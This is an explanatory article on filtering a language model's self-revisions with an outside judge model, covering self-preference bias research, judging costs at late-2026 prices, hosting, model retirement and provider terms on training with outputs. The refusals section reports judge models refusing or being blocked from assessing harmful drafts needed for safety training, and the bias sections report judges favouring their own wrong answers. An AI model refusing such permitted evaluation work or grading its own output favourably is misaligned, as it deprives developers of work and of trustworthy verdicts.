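# The practical costs of using an outside judge model to filter a model's self-revisions

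## How revisions are filtered, and why another model is asked to judge

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from a very large body of writing. To make it a useful assistant, developers train it further on examples of good answers. Having people write those examples is slow and costs money, so developers often have the model write them instead. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it, and the developers then train the model on the new version. The new version is called a *self-revision*, and the model that writes it and is later trained on it is called the *generator*.

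Some self-revisions are no better than the drafts they replace, and some are worse, so developers often filter revisions before training on them. Either the generator decides which of its own revisions to keep, which is called *self-judging*, or a different model, called an *outside judge*, decides. The usual argument for an outside judge is that models rate their own writing too highly. There is good evidence for this, though it is less clear-cut than the argument suggests.

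### From prompt to revision

The best-known version of this procedure comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They collected prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and let a chatbot respond. They then used one prewritten instruction to have the chatbot identify what was harmful in its response, and a second to have it rewrite the response accordingly. They drew the instructions at random in each round from a list of 16 written principles, and ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts.

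An invented case shows what can go right and wrong. Suppose the prompt is "Can I take ibuprofen while I'm on warfarin?" (warfarin is a blood thinner), and the draft answers that ibuprofen is a common painkiller and fine for most people. The principle is to correct anything that could endanger the reader's health. The critique points out that the draft ignores the danger of bleeding. Here are two revisions the model might then write:

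- **Good:** "Not without asking your doctor or pharmacist. Ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take warfarin. Paracetamol is often the safer choice."
- **Bad:** "Great question, and it's wise to check! Ibuprofen is a trusted painkiller that millions of people use every day. Most people on warfarin can take it without trouble, but always listen to your body."

The bad revision is longer and friendlier than the draft and sounds cautious, but it is still wrong on the only point that matters. A filter has to keep the first revision and drop the second.

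Bai and colleagues used no such filter at this stage. They trained on the revisions from every round, even though the critiques from their largest model often contained inaccurate or overstated complaints. They probably didn't need a filter because harmful content was easy to remove. The first revision almost always removed most of it, whatever the critique said. Correcting a factual error is harder than removing an insult, and a rewrite can easily leave the error in place or add a new one.

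### Verdicts, and what training does with them

The judge's output on one item is its *verdict*. The judge may score each text separately, and the developer then keeps a revision if it clears a threshold or outscores its draft. In *pairwise judging*, the judge reads the draft and the revision together and picks the better one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studies a third format, the rubric, where the judge answers yes or no to a list of specific criteria ("warns about bleeding").

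Pairwise judging is popular because a score of 7 may mean different things on different prompts. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a training method where one model both writes and judges, uses comparisons on the grounds that relative judgements are easier and more reliable than absolute ones. But a pairwise verdict only ranks the two answers, so the judge still picks a winner when the draft and the revision both wrongly tell the warfarin patient to go ahead.

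A judge's choice can also depend on the order in which it sees the two texts. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that swapping the texts made GPT-4 reverse its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. The standard remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and count the result as a tie if the answers differ.

Developers use the verdicts in one of two ways. The first is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce the texts it is given, so the verdict decides whether a revision is kept as training data. If the judge wrongly drops a good revision, the training set loses one example, but if it keeps a bad one, the model is trained to imitate it.

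*Preference training* needs two texts per prompt, a chosen one and a rejected one, and makes the first more likely relative to the second. In its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), training minimises this quantity for each pair:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen text and $y_r$ is the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives a text, $\pi_0$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training, $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The judge's verdict affects the formula only by deciding which text is labelled $c$ and which $r$. A wrong verdict swaps the labels, so training pushes the model towards the worse text and away from the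 better one. In this respect, a bad judge does more harm in preference training than in SFT.

### Refine-n-Judge: one model in both roles

*Refine-n-Judge* (2025), by Cayir, Tao and colleagues at Meta, describes a pipeline in which a single model judges its own revisions. The model, for instance Llama 3.3-70B, receives a question with an existing answer, writes feedback and rewrites the answer. It then compares the old and new versions side by side, scoring each from 0 to 10 on accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance, and the higher total wins. The pipeline alternates which version comes first. If the new version wins, it becomes the draft for the next round. The loop ends when the old version wins, or after ten rounds.

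Cayir and colleagues ran this on about 78,000 questions from TULU, a public collection of training examples. Refinement stopped after one or two rounds for roughly seven in ten questions. They then used only the final answer to each question for supervised fine-tuning.

The filter helped. With the judge, the fifth answer in a chain beat the second in 81% of comparisons, compared with 33% when the model kept rewriting without one. Llama 3.1-8B also scored higher on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, when trained on the refined answers (84.8%) than when trained on the original ones (79.3%).

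However, most of these measurements are also judgments by language models. When four models compared the two trained versions of Llama 3.1-8B, GPT-4 preferred the one trained on refined data 61.6% of the time, Claude 62.1%, Gemini 64.2% and Llama 3.3-70B 69.3%. Llama 3.3-70B also gave the highest figure when the trained model was a 70B model. These gaps are modest and have other possible explanations, but they are what one would expect if Llama judges favour data that a Llama model wrote and selected.

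The judge was also least reliable when deciding whether to stop, which is where the loop depends on it most. Cayir and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers ten more times in random order. It always preferred the first rewrite to the original answer. Its agreement with its earlier choices fell to 80% within four refinements, and it was close to 50%, or nearly chance, between the last accepted answer and the one it had rejected.

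### Do models favour their own text?

*Self-preference bias* is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. It damages a filter more than random errors do, because random errors add noise to the training data but this bias pushes every verdict the same way. If the generator judges its own revisions and favours its own habits, revisions with those habits pass the filter, training strengthens the habits, and a model with stronger habits judges the next round.

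Panickssery and colleagues ran the early experiment that most later work cites. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, and each model compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by people. All three favoured their own. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it grew as their recognition improved.

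In that experiment, though, Panickssery and colleagues compared a model's text with someone else's, whereas in a revision filter the generator usually wrote both the draft and the revision, so authorship alone cannot favor either one. Refine-n-Judge is a partial exception because its first drafts came from a public dataset, so the round with perfect agreement compared the model's own rewrite with text from elsewhere. For the bias to matter when the generator wrote both versions, the revision has to match the generator's preferences more closely than the draft does without being better.

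In *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), models translated sentences, then criticised and revised their translations for ten rounds, keeping a revision only if they scored it higher than the version it would replace. For translations from Yoruba to English, a human rater scored 50 examples from the start and 50 from the end on a scale from −25 to 0. The gap between GPT-4's score for its own work and the human score grew from 8.06 to 14.6 points, and Gemini's gap grew from 9.62 to 17.6. The human scores showed no measurable improvement for either model.

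In one example of this failure from the study, the source describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 wrote about four rats that had *developed* diabetes, and both the human and GPT-4 scored this −11. Two revisions later, the wording had changed slightly but the errors remained. The human score was still −11, while GPT-4 gave the text a perfect 0.

Xu and colleagues also asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to reword another system's translations in their own style, without trying to improve them. The quality fell, and each model overrated the text more than before. So rewriting alone can raise the score a model gives to a text. The main weakness is that the human evidence for the bias figures comes from a single graduate student, although an automatic metric that compares translations with a reference also showed no improvement in quality.

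In this study, outside feedback improved the translations from round to round and reduced the bias. But the outside model had access to the correct translation, and most outside judges have no correct answer to check against. The result is therefore evidence only that accurate feedback helps.

### How much of the preference is earned

A strong model that picks its own answer may be right. Comparing raw scores cannot separate merit from favouritism, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures a judge's scores against independent "gold" judgements. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had eleven models compare their own solutions with those of seven others on mathematics, factual knowledge and programming tasks with checkable answers. On the mathematics problems where exactly one of the two solutions was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 96.57% of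 the cases where it chose its own solution.

Despite that result, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time when it was wrong and its rival was right. The two figures are compatible. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, the model is right on 96 and its rival is right on the other four. If the model always picks itself on the 96 and does so 86% of the time on the four, about 97% of its votes for itself are correct. But a filter is meant to catch the model's four wrong answers, and self-judging would miss most of them.

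Favouritism may not explain those four either. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks that answer just as often, its choice has nothing to do with authorship. Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference went beyond this control. Llama 3.1-8B showed no such excess in mathematics, but Qwen2.5-72B showed a large one on a test of factual knowledge. On average, it gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning, about 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

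Given this result, a developer should expect an outside judge to fix only the part of the problem that comes from a model judging its own work. The larger part comes from judging answers to questions the judge can't answer itself, and an outside judge helps with that only if it can answer questions the generator gets wrong.

Not all models favour their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between answers that two other models had scored as practically equal. They counted how often each model picked its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, most strongly LongCat-Flash-Chat (31 percentage points). Nine disfavoured them, most strongly Claude Sonnet 4.5 (23 points), and three showed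 almost no preference either way.

The opposing evidence that is hardest to explain away comes from Pombal and colleagues. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a given test, so differences in taste could not explain the results. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programming failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. Harder problems explained some of this, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 among problems of similar difficulty. Most of the other judges they tested on code showed smaller ratios, and a few showed no bias. The bias was considerably worse in pairwise judging than with scores or rubrics, which is a problem for anyone who chose pairwise judging for its reliability.

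Pombal and colleagues also found that judges favour models from their own family, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work in which judges favour models that merely function like them. A larger model from the generator's family may therefore not be a reliable outside judge. Because the bias varies so much from model to model, a developer would do well to measure it in their own generator before adding an outside judge.

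### A running example

Suppose a developer has 50,000 prompts. The generator writes a draft and a revision for each, and an outside judge compares the two. This takes 50,000 judgments, or 100,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The winning revisions are used for SFT, or for preference training as the chosen texts, with their drafts as the rejected ones. The developer has to pay for the judging calls and comply with provider terms that restrict training with a rival's model. The judge may also be too weak to assess the generator, and its preferences and hidden traits can pass into the trained model.

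## What the judging calls cost

Providers charge for a judge's work by the *token*, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. By the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *Pricing*, a token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. Tokens that the model writes cost more than tokens it reads, typically three to eight times as much at late-2026 prices. The bill for filtering a set of revisions is:

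$$\text{cost} = \text{items} \times \text{orders} \times \text{votes} \times \text{criteria} \times (t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

Here $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens the judge reads and writes in one call, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the corresponding prices per token.

Each item is a draft paired with its revision. The number of orders is two if the judge sees each pair both ways round, which cancels any preference for the text that comes first. Votes are repeats of the same call, and the developer takes the majority answer to even out chance variation. Criteria count separately when the developer asks about each in its own call, for example to keep a friendly tone from raising the mark for accuracy.

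In the running example, judging 50,000 pairs in both orders takes 100,000 calls. Suppose each call has 2,000 input tokens (the instructions, the prompt and the two answers) and 300 output tokens (a short explanation and a choice). The calls then use 200 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens. At an illustrative $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the input costs $1,000 and the output $750, for a total of $1,750.

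That is cheap for a training run, but more calls and longer outputs can raise it quickly. Five votes on each of four criteria mean 20 times as many calls, which raises the bill to $35,000. Reasoning also adds to the bill, because many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and providers charge for it as output. A judge that writes 3,000 tokens per call instead of 300 raises the output cost of the single pass from $750 to $7,500. With five votes on each of four criteria as well, the total is $170,000.

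### Which multipliers are worth paying for

Repeated votes are the easiest calls to cut. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 general-purpose language models as judges on 534 human-labelled items, most of them about whether an answer was harmful or otherwise undesirable. They had the 12 best models judge every item five times at temperature 0, the setting that makes output most repeatable. Agreement between the runs never fell below 95.54%, so taking five votes under those conditions would change few verdicts while costing five times as much as one.

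Majority voting helps more at higher temperatures, where the judge's answers vary, but it only removes random errors. If the judge has wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, it will probably vote that way all five times.

Biskupski and Kleber also tried a second call in which the same model reviewed its first verdict and corrected any mistakes. Nearly every combination of model and prompt did worse with the review. The drop was slight for GPT-4o and larger for some small models. A developer who adds this step pays for an extra call, with a longer input, and probably gets worse verdicts.

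Separate calls for each criterion are easier to defend, but the judge has to process the same texts in every call. At the illustrative prices, judging four criteria in four calls costs $7,000. Judging all four in one call, with 300 tokens of output for each criterion, costs $4,000, but the developer then has to check that the judge's answer on one criterion doesn't influence its answers on the others.

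Reasoning is the hardest choice to settle in general. In the same tests, asking the judge to reason step by step helped models with 32 billion parameters or more, but most smaller models did better with simpler prompts. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) A developer should at least choose the setting deliberately, because leaving it at the default may mean paying for reasoning without knowing whether it improves the verdicts. Google includes thinking tokens in its output price, and *Models & Pricing*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists thinking as the default mode for its models.

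### The bill at late-2026 prices

Batch processing, where requests wait in a queue instead of getting an immediate answer, suits this kind of work. Anthropic and Google halve their prices for it, and so does OpenAI, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. DeepSeek lists no batch rate but charges half price outside peak hours, which are seven hours a day on weekdays.

The other discount is caching. If many requests begin with the same text, the provider can store its processed form and charge much less for reading it again. To get this discount, a developer should put the judging instructions at the start of every request and the pair of answers at the end. In the running example, suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 input tokens are instructions that never change.

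The bills below are for one pass over the 50,000 pairs in both orders, with 300 output tokens per call. The prices come from OpenAI's developer price list, *Flagship models*, as of November 2026, and from Anthropic's October and DeepSeek's September price lists. "Half price" means the batch rate for the first two judges and the off-peak rate for DeepSeek.

| Judge | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Full price | Half price | Half price with caching |
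|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (frontier) | $8 / $40 | $2,800 | $1,400 | $944 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | $1 / $5 | $350 | $175 | $121 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.32 / $3.96 | $383 | $191 | $115 |

The last column is a best case because it leaves out the small charge for storing the text and assumes that every request finds the stored copy. Kimi's *BatchJob Pricing*, which covers the models of the Chinese company Moonshot, warns that cache hits are not guaranteed in batch mode because the requests run in parallel. Caching also doesn't reduce the charge for output. If GPT-6.2 Astra writes 3,000 tokens per call, the half-price bill is $6,800, and caching takes only $456 off it.

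The choice of judge affects the cost more than either discount does. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, costs the same per token as GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI lists its small model GPT-6 Luna at 5 cents and 25 cents per million tokens on Flex, a half-price service that it is winding down. At those prices, the whole pass would cost $17.50. Five votes on each of four criteria would raise that to $350, still an eighth of what GPT-6.2 Astra costs for a single pass at full price.

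These figures will soon be out of date. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% three weeks after introducing it. That would have reduced the bill in the running example from about $380 to $76. Prices also go up. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at $2 and $10 until the end of November and at twice that from December 1, which raises the cost of the same pass from $700 to $1,400.

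A judge far better than anything available in 2023 now costs less per judgment. JudgeLM, a 2023 paper on a model trained to act as a judge, put the cost of 100,000 judgments at about $4,000, or 4 cents each. A call in the running example costs 2.8 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra at full price and about a third of a cent with Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison is loose because the texts were not the same length.

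### What a dearer judge buys

A more expensive judge isn't always more accurate. Biskupski and Kleber found that Gemini 1.5 Flash judged more accurately than the more expensive Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are old now, but the result is a reason to test a cheap judge before ruling it out.

Showing the judge the source document may also improve its accuracy more than paying for a more expensive judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Each judge looked for errors in text written from a source document, with and without the source in view. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items the judge flags and the share of good items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. On one benchmark, the three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source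 and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Showing the source raised the scores by about 0.2, roughly ten times the gap of about 0.02 between the best and worst judges.

For the warfarin question, the equivalent of a source would be the ibuprofen entry in a drug-interaction reference. Adding 2,000 tokens of reference text to every call would raise Claude Haiku 4.5's full-price bill from $350 to $550, still only a fifth of GPT-6.2 Astra's bill without the reference. Less text may be enough, since Kumar and colleagues' judge found 98% as many errors with the most relevant 11% of a source as with the full source. But someone has to find the right passage for each prompt, and for many prompts, such as a request for advice on a difficult conversation, there isn't one.

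Testing a judge costs little compared with the full run. If the developer has people label 500 pairs, judging each pair in both orders takes 1,000 calls, which cost $28 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $3.50 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The human labels will cost far more than the calls. A small sample may be enough to rule out bad candidates. Biskupski and Kleber first screened 30 models on about 30 items per dataset to save time and money, and the results on the full datasets were largely the same.

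### Self-judging costs money too

None of these bills is the true cost of choosing an outside judge, because the generator would also have to read the pairs and write verdicts if it judged its own revisions. The cost of going outside is the difference:

$$\text{extra cost} = \text{cost}_{\text{outside judge}} - \text{cost}_{\text{self-judging}}$$

Suppose the generator is DeepSeek V4-Pro, priced at DeepSeek's peak rates. Self-judging then costs $383. Using GPT-6.2 Astra as the outside judge costs about $2,400 more than that at full price. Using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that Google listed in August 2026 at $0.30 and $2.50 per million tokens, costs $135, which is $248 less than self-judging. An outside judge saves money whenever it is sufficiently smaller than the generator. However, such a small judge may be unable to assess the generator's answers, which is often a more serious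 problem than the cost.

Developers who run the generator on their own machines can easily overlook the cost of self-judging because nobody bills them for it, but it can be a large part of the total. Suppose the generator reads 1,500 tokens and writes 800 per prompt to produce the draft, critique and revision. At the illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, writing all 50,000 revisions costs $1,375, while judging them in both orders costs $1,750.

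### Renting a judge or hosting one

A developer can only rent a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, but can run an open-weight judge on their own machines or a hosting company's. Competition between hosts can lower the price, though it doesn't always. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* compares nine companies that offer that model. At their peak rates, the pass over the running example would cost between about $41 and $96. But when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked at Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, seven providers already offered it, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 and $15. At that price, the pass would cost $1,050, more than twice as much as with Claude Haiku 4.5 at full price.

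Hosting a judge model requires enough memory to hold its parameters, which usually take two bytes each. A judge with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 140 gigabytes before it processes any text, more than one 80-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU) can hold. Storing each parameter in one byte halves the requirement but may reduce quality. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters needs 28 gigabytes and fits easily on one GPU. Biskupski and Kleber found that one model of this size, Qwen2.5 14B, agreed closely with the human labels on their fairly basic tasks.

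Self-judging has an advantage because the generator is already in memory. An outside judge needs its own GPUs unless the developer unloads the generator, loads the judge and swaps them back afterwards.

The cost of hosting depends on how fast the machines work and how busy they are. Suppose a developer rents four GPUs at an illustrative $3 an hour each, and together they can either read 20,000 tokens a second or write 3,000. Reading the 200 million input tokens takes about 2.8 hours and writing the 30 million output tokens takes another 2.8, so the pass costs $67. If the developer keeps the machines for a week and uses them only for this pass, it costs $2,016, which is more than GPT-6.2 Astra costs in batch mode. Hosting therefore makes sense for a developer who runs the judge constantly or already has idle GPUs. A developer who filters one dataset is better off paying for an API, especially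 once an engineer's time is counted.

Judging also takes time. Biskupski and Kleber dropped three open-weight judges, Phi-4 14B and the 14B and 32B versions of DeepSeek-R1, partly because they took exceptionally long to answer without being more accurate than models of similar or smaller size. DeepSeek limits each customer to 500 simultaneous requests to V4-Pro. At that limit, if each call takes ten seconds, 100,000 calls take a little over half an hour, but the version with five votes and four criteria takes 11 hours.

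### Delay inside a training loop

Slow verdicts do no harm if the developer filters all the revisions once and trains afterwards, but they cause delays in a loop. In Refine-n-Judge, for example, each rewrite has to wait for the verdict on the previous one. Other developers retrain the generator after each round of revisions, so their training machines have to wait for the verdicts every round.

Developers get larger discounts if they can wait longer for results. OpenAI takes 30% off GPT-6.2 Astra requests if it has up to two hours to complete them, and 40% off if it has up to eight. Its fast mode costs twice the standard rate. The pass in the running example costs $1,400 in batch mode and $5,600 in fast mode, for the same verdicts.

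The eight-hour discount saves $1,120 on the pass, but GPUs may sit idle during the wait. If GPUs cost $3 an hour, each idle one costs $24 over eight hours, so waiting the full eight hours saves money only if fewer than about 47 GPUs are idle. A large developer could avoid the loss by giving its GPUs other work, or by training on one batch of revisions while the judge assesses the next. In the second case, the judge would always be assessing text from a slightly older version of the generator.

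### Refusals and other wasted calls

Some calls produce no verdict. This is a particular problem for safety training because it needs revisions of harmful drafts, and many models and providers block harmful text even when asked only to assess it.

Biskupski and Kleber had to exclude three OpenAI models, o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, because content filters blocked inputs that seemed harmful or illegal. Some of the remaining models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, occasionally refused. Llama 3.3 70B was especially prone to refusing, so running an open-weight judge on the developer's own machines doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Most of the models still handled harmful text reliably, and GPT-4o was the most accurate judge in the study despite its refusals. There is little evidence on how often refusals happen, because the datasets on undesirable content held only 34 to 113 items each and the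 models are no longer current.

Refusals add little direct cost. Suppose 10,000 of the 50,000 prompts aim to draw out harmful answers and the judge refuses a tenth of these pairs. Even if the provider bills for all 2,000 refused calls (two per pair) in full, they cost $56 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The loss of data is more serious, because a judge is most likely to refuse the pairs with the most harmful drafts, which may be the examples the developer wanted for safety training. If the pipeline treats a missing verdict as "drop", these pairs disappear from the training set unnoticed. A developer should count refusals separately and send those pairs to another judge or to a person.

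A provider can also pass a request to a different model. Anthropic does this with many questions about biology and cybersecurity that Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards flag. In most of Anthropic's applications, the older models Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 answer instead. Developers who call Fable 5.2 from their own programs have to set up this fallback themselves. If they do, some verdicts in the dataset come from a judge they never tested, so they need to record which model produced each one.

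Other calls fail because the program that collects the verdicts can't parse the answer. When Biskupski and Kleber asked judges of up to 32 billion parameters to reason step by step about attempts to trick a model into harmful answers, only 74% to 85% of the outputs had the right format. If every retry had the same chance of success, getting a usable verdict on each item would take 18% to 35% more calls. At temperature 0, though, an identical request will probably fail the same way, so the developer has to change the prompt or the temperature. Making the program more tolerant, where possible, costs less. Gemini 1.5 Pro often left out closing brackets, and Biskupski and Kleber adjusted their program to accept its answers rather than drop the model.

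Batch jobs can also need retries. On Kimi, tasks expire if they don't finish within the time window the developer sets, and the developer then has to resubmit them.

### When the provider retires the judge

Rented judge models also become unavailable, sometimes in the middle of a project. Moonshot plans to retire all its K2 models by the end of December 2026, according to Kimi's *Model Pricing*. A provider may also close a developer's account for breaking its terms.

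A replacement under the old name is harder to notice. According to its announcement, DeepSeek retired V4-Flash in September 2026 but kept the old name working and temporarily sent its requests to the newer V4.1-Flash. A developer using V4-Flash to filter revisions would have kept receiving verdicts, but from a different judge and with no error message. DeepSeek also announced that it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from September 14, four days after the new model's launch. It reversed that plan before it took effect, according to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026).

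A new judge may have different preferences and use the scoring scale differently, so a threshold of 7 out of 10 that worked with the old judge may let through too many or too few revisions. The safest response is to judge everything again, which costs as much as the first time. A cheaper option is to have the new judge compare a sample of old pairs and check how often it disagrees with the old judge. Judging 1,000 pairs in both orders costs $56 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the developer needs to redo the rest only if the disagreement is large. Providers can't withdraw weights that a developer has already downloaded, so a project that will keep collecting verdicts for a year or more has a good reason to choose an open-weight judge, even if a closed one is cheaper per call.

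## What provider terms say about training with a judge's verdicts

A developer who rents a closed judge accepts the provider's terms, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict what customers may train with their services. In the running example, the developer wants to use the judge's verdicts to choose training data for a general-purpose assistant. If that assistant competes with the provider's models, all three contracts almost certainly forbid this unless the provider agrees. The argument that a keep-or-drop verdict isn't training text has some force against one of the clauses but little against the others.

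### The clauses in force in late 2026

Under OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025, customers may not "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with its products and services. OpenAI allows two exceptions. Customers may use outputs to develop models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute these models or sell them to third parties. They may also use outputs to fine-tune or customise OpenAI's own models through its services.

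The exceptions have barely changed since OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023). The current agreement is dated January 1, 2026, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, had recorded no change to it by October 21. The version for US government customers, which OpenAI agreed with the government's purchasing agency in April 2026, has the same restriction and exceptions, so the standard agreement very probably does too. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated in November, override the agreement where they conflict, but add no exception for judging or training.

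The fine-tuning exception clearly allows the developer to use a GPT model as the judge if the generator is also an OpenAI model. But the two models may then belong to the same family, which could bring back some of the bias that an outside judge is meant to avoid.

Under section D.4 of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may not access the service to build a competing product, or "to train competing AI models", without Anthropic's express approval. They also may not help anyone else do so. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which is part of the same contract, also forbids customers to "use outputs to train an AI model" without prior authorization, whether or not the model competes with Anthropic's. That version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

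Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbids customers to "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services". These terms don't cover direct use of Google Cloud services, so a developer who uses Gemini through Google Cloud has to check the Cloud terms instead. Anthropic's Usage Policy applies even to customers who use Claude through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller.

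| Clause | What the customer may not do | Which models it covers | How to get permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Services Agreement 3.3(e) | Use outputs to develop a model | Competing models, with two exceptions | An order form with different terms, which overrides the agreement |
| Anthropic, Commercial Terms D.4 | Access the service to train a model | Competing models | Express approval |
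| Anthropic, Usage Policy | Use outputs to train a model | Any AI model | Prior authorization |
| Google, Gemini API terms | Use the service to develop a model | Competing models | No route given in the clause |

### A verdict is an output

Two of the four clauses apply only to outputs, but a bare verdict counts as one. OpenAI defines output as "output from the Services based on the Input", and Anthropic defines outputs as "responses generated by the Services to Inputs". Neither definition sets a minimum length, so a judge that reads a draft and a revision and writes only the letter B has produced an output under both.

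Both companies transfer their rights in the outputs to the customer, but ownership doesn't override the customer's agreement not to use them for certain purposes. Anthropic transfers its rights only if the customer complies with its terms.

Unlike the verdicts, the drafts and revisions are inputs to the judge, and customers keep their rights in inputs. Because the generator wrote them, the developer can truthfully say that the training set contains no text written by the judge.

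### Does choosing data count as using the judge to train?

The developer's case looks best when written as a formula. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the judge keeps revision $i$ and 0 if it drops it. Supervised fine-tuning then minimises

$$L = -\sum_i v_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the revision and $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives it. Every $y_i$ is the generator's own text. The judge supplies only the $v_i$, at most one bit of information per pair, and all 50,000 of them would fit in about 6 kilobytes. If the judge had instead written 50,000 answers of 300 tokens each, the developer would be training on about 60 megabytes of its text. Distillation in the usual sense means the second of these, and filtering looks very different.

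But the argument is flawed because every term in the formula contains $v_i$, which means the verdicts determine which texts the model learns from. A developer who pays for verdicts to improve the trained model can hardly deny using them to develop it.

OpenAI's clause concerns using outputs to "develop" a model, which probably includes filtering training data with a judge's verdicts. Choosing training data is an ordinary part of developing a model, and nothing in the clause limits it to copying. The agreement doesn't define "develop", so a developer could argue that it means only training on the outputs themselves, but that argument is much weaker.

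The argument fails against Anthropic's section D.4 and Google's clause because neither depends on outputs. A developer who sends 50,000 pairs to Claude to decide what a rival model should learn is accessing the service to train that model, whatever form the verdicts take. The same applies to using Gemini to develop a competing model. Whether these clauses apply therefore depends only on whether the model competes.

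Anthropic's Usage Policy leaves the most room for training with a judge's verdicts. Its examples of using outputs to train a model are "model scraping" and "model distillation", and a filter that selects the generator's own text doesn't closely resemble either. Still, they are only examples, and a training run that depends on Claude's verdicts does use outputs in the everyday sense. The current policy mentions only outputs, but an older version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), barred the unauthorized use of "prompts and completions" to train a model. The pairs that a developer sends to a judge are part of the prompt, so that version, read literally, would have barred developers from training on their own revisions once Claude had judged them.

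In July 2026, Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* listed using outputs as "training targets" among the prohibited uses. A training target is what a model learns to reproduce, so in supervised fine-tuning the targets are the revisions, not the verdicts. But the same list also includes general-purpose chatbots and models designed for open-ended text generation, so showing that the verdicts aren't targets doesn't help a developer who is building an assistant.

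The help page is also inconsistent about models that don't compete. It permits customers to train tools for tasks such as sentiment analysis, content categorization and summarization, but also states that they need written permission to train or develop AI models. The page is older than the current Usage Policy, and section D.2 of the Commercial Terms doesn't list it among the policies that form part of the contract. A developer who wants to train even a small classifier on Claude's verdicts would be wise to ask Anthropic first.

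### Other ways to use the verdicts

The argument about training text gets weaker if the developer uses more than the verdict. In the running example, the judge also writes a short explanation. If the generator revises its answer using that explanation, the explanation's content and perhaps its wording end up in the training set. For the warfarin question, the judge might write that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, and the generator might add that sentence to its revision. The developer can then no longer say that the judge only chose between finished texts. Discarding the explanations avoids this problem, but not the ones above.

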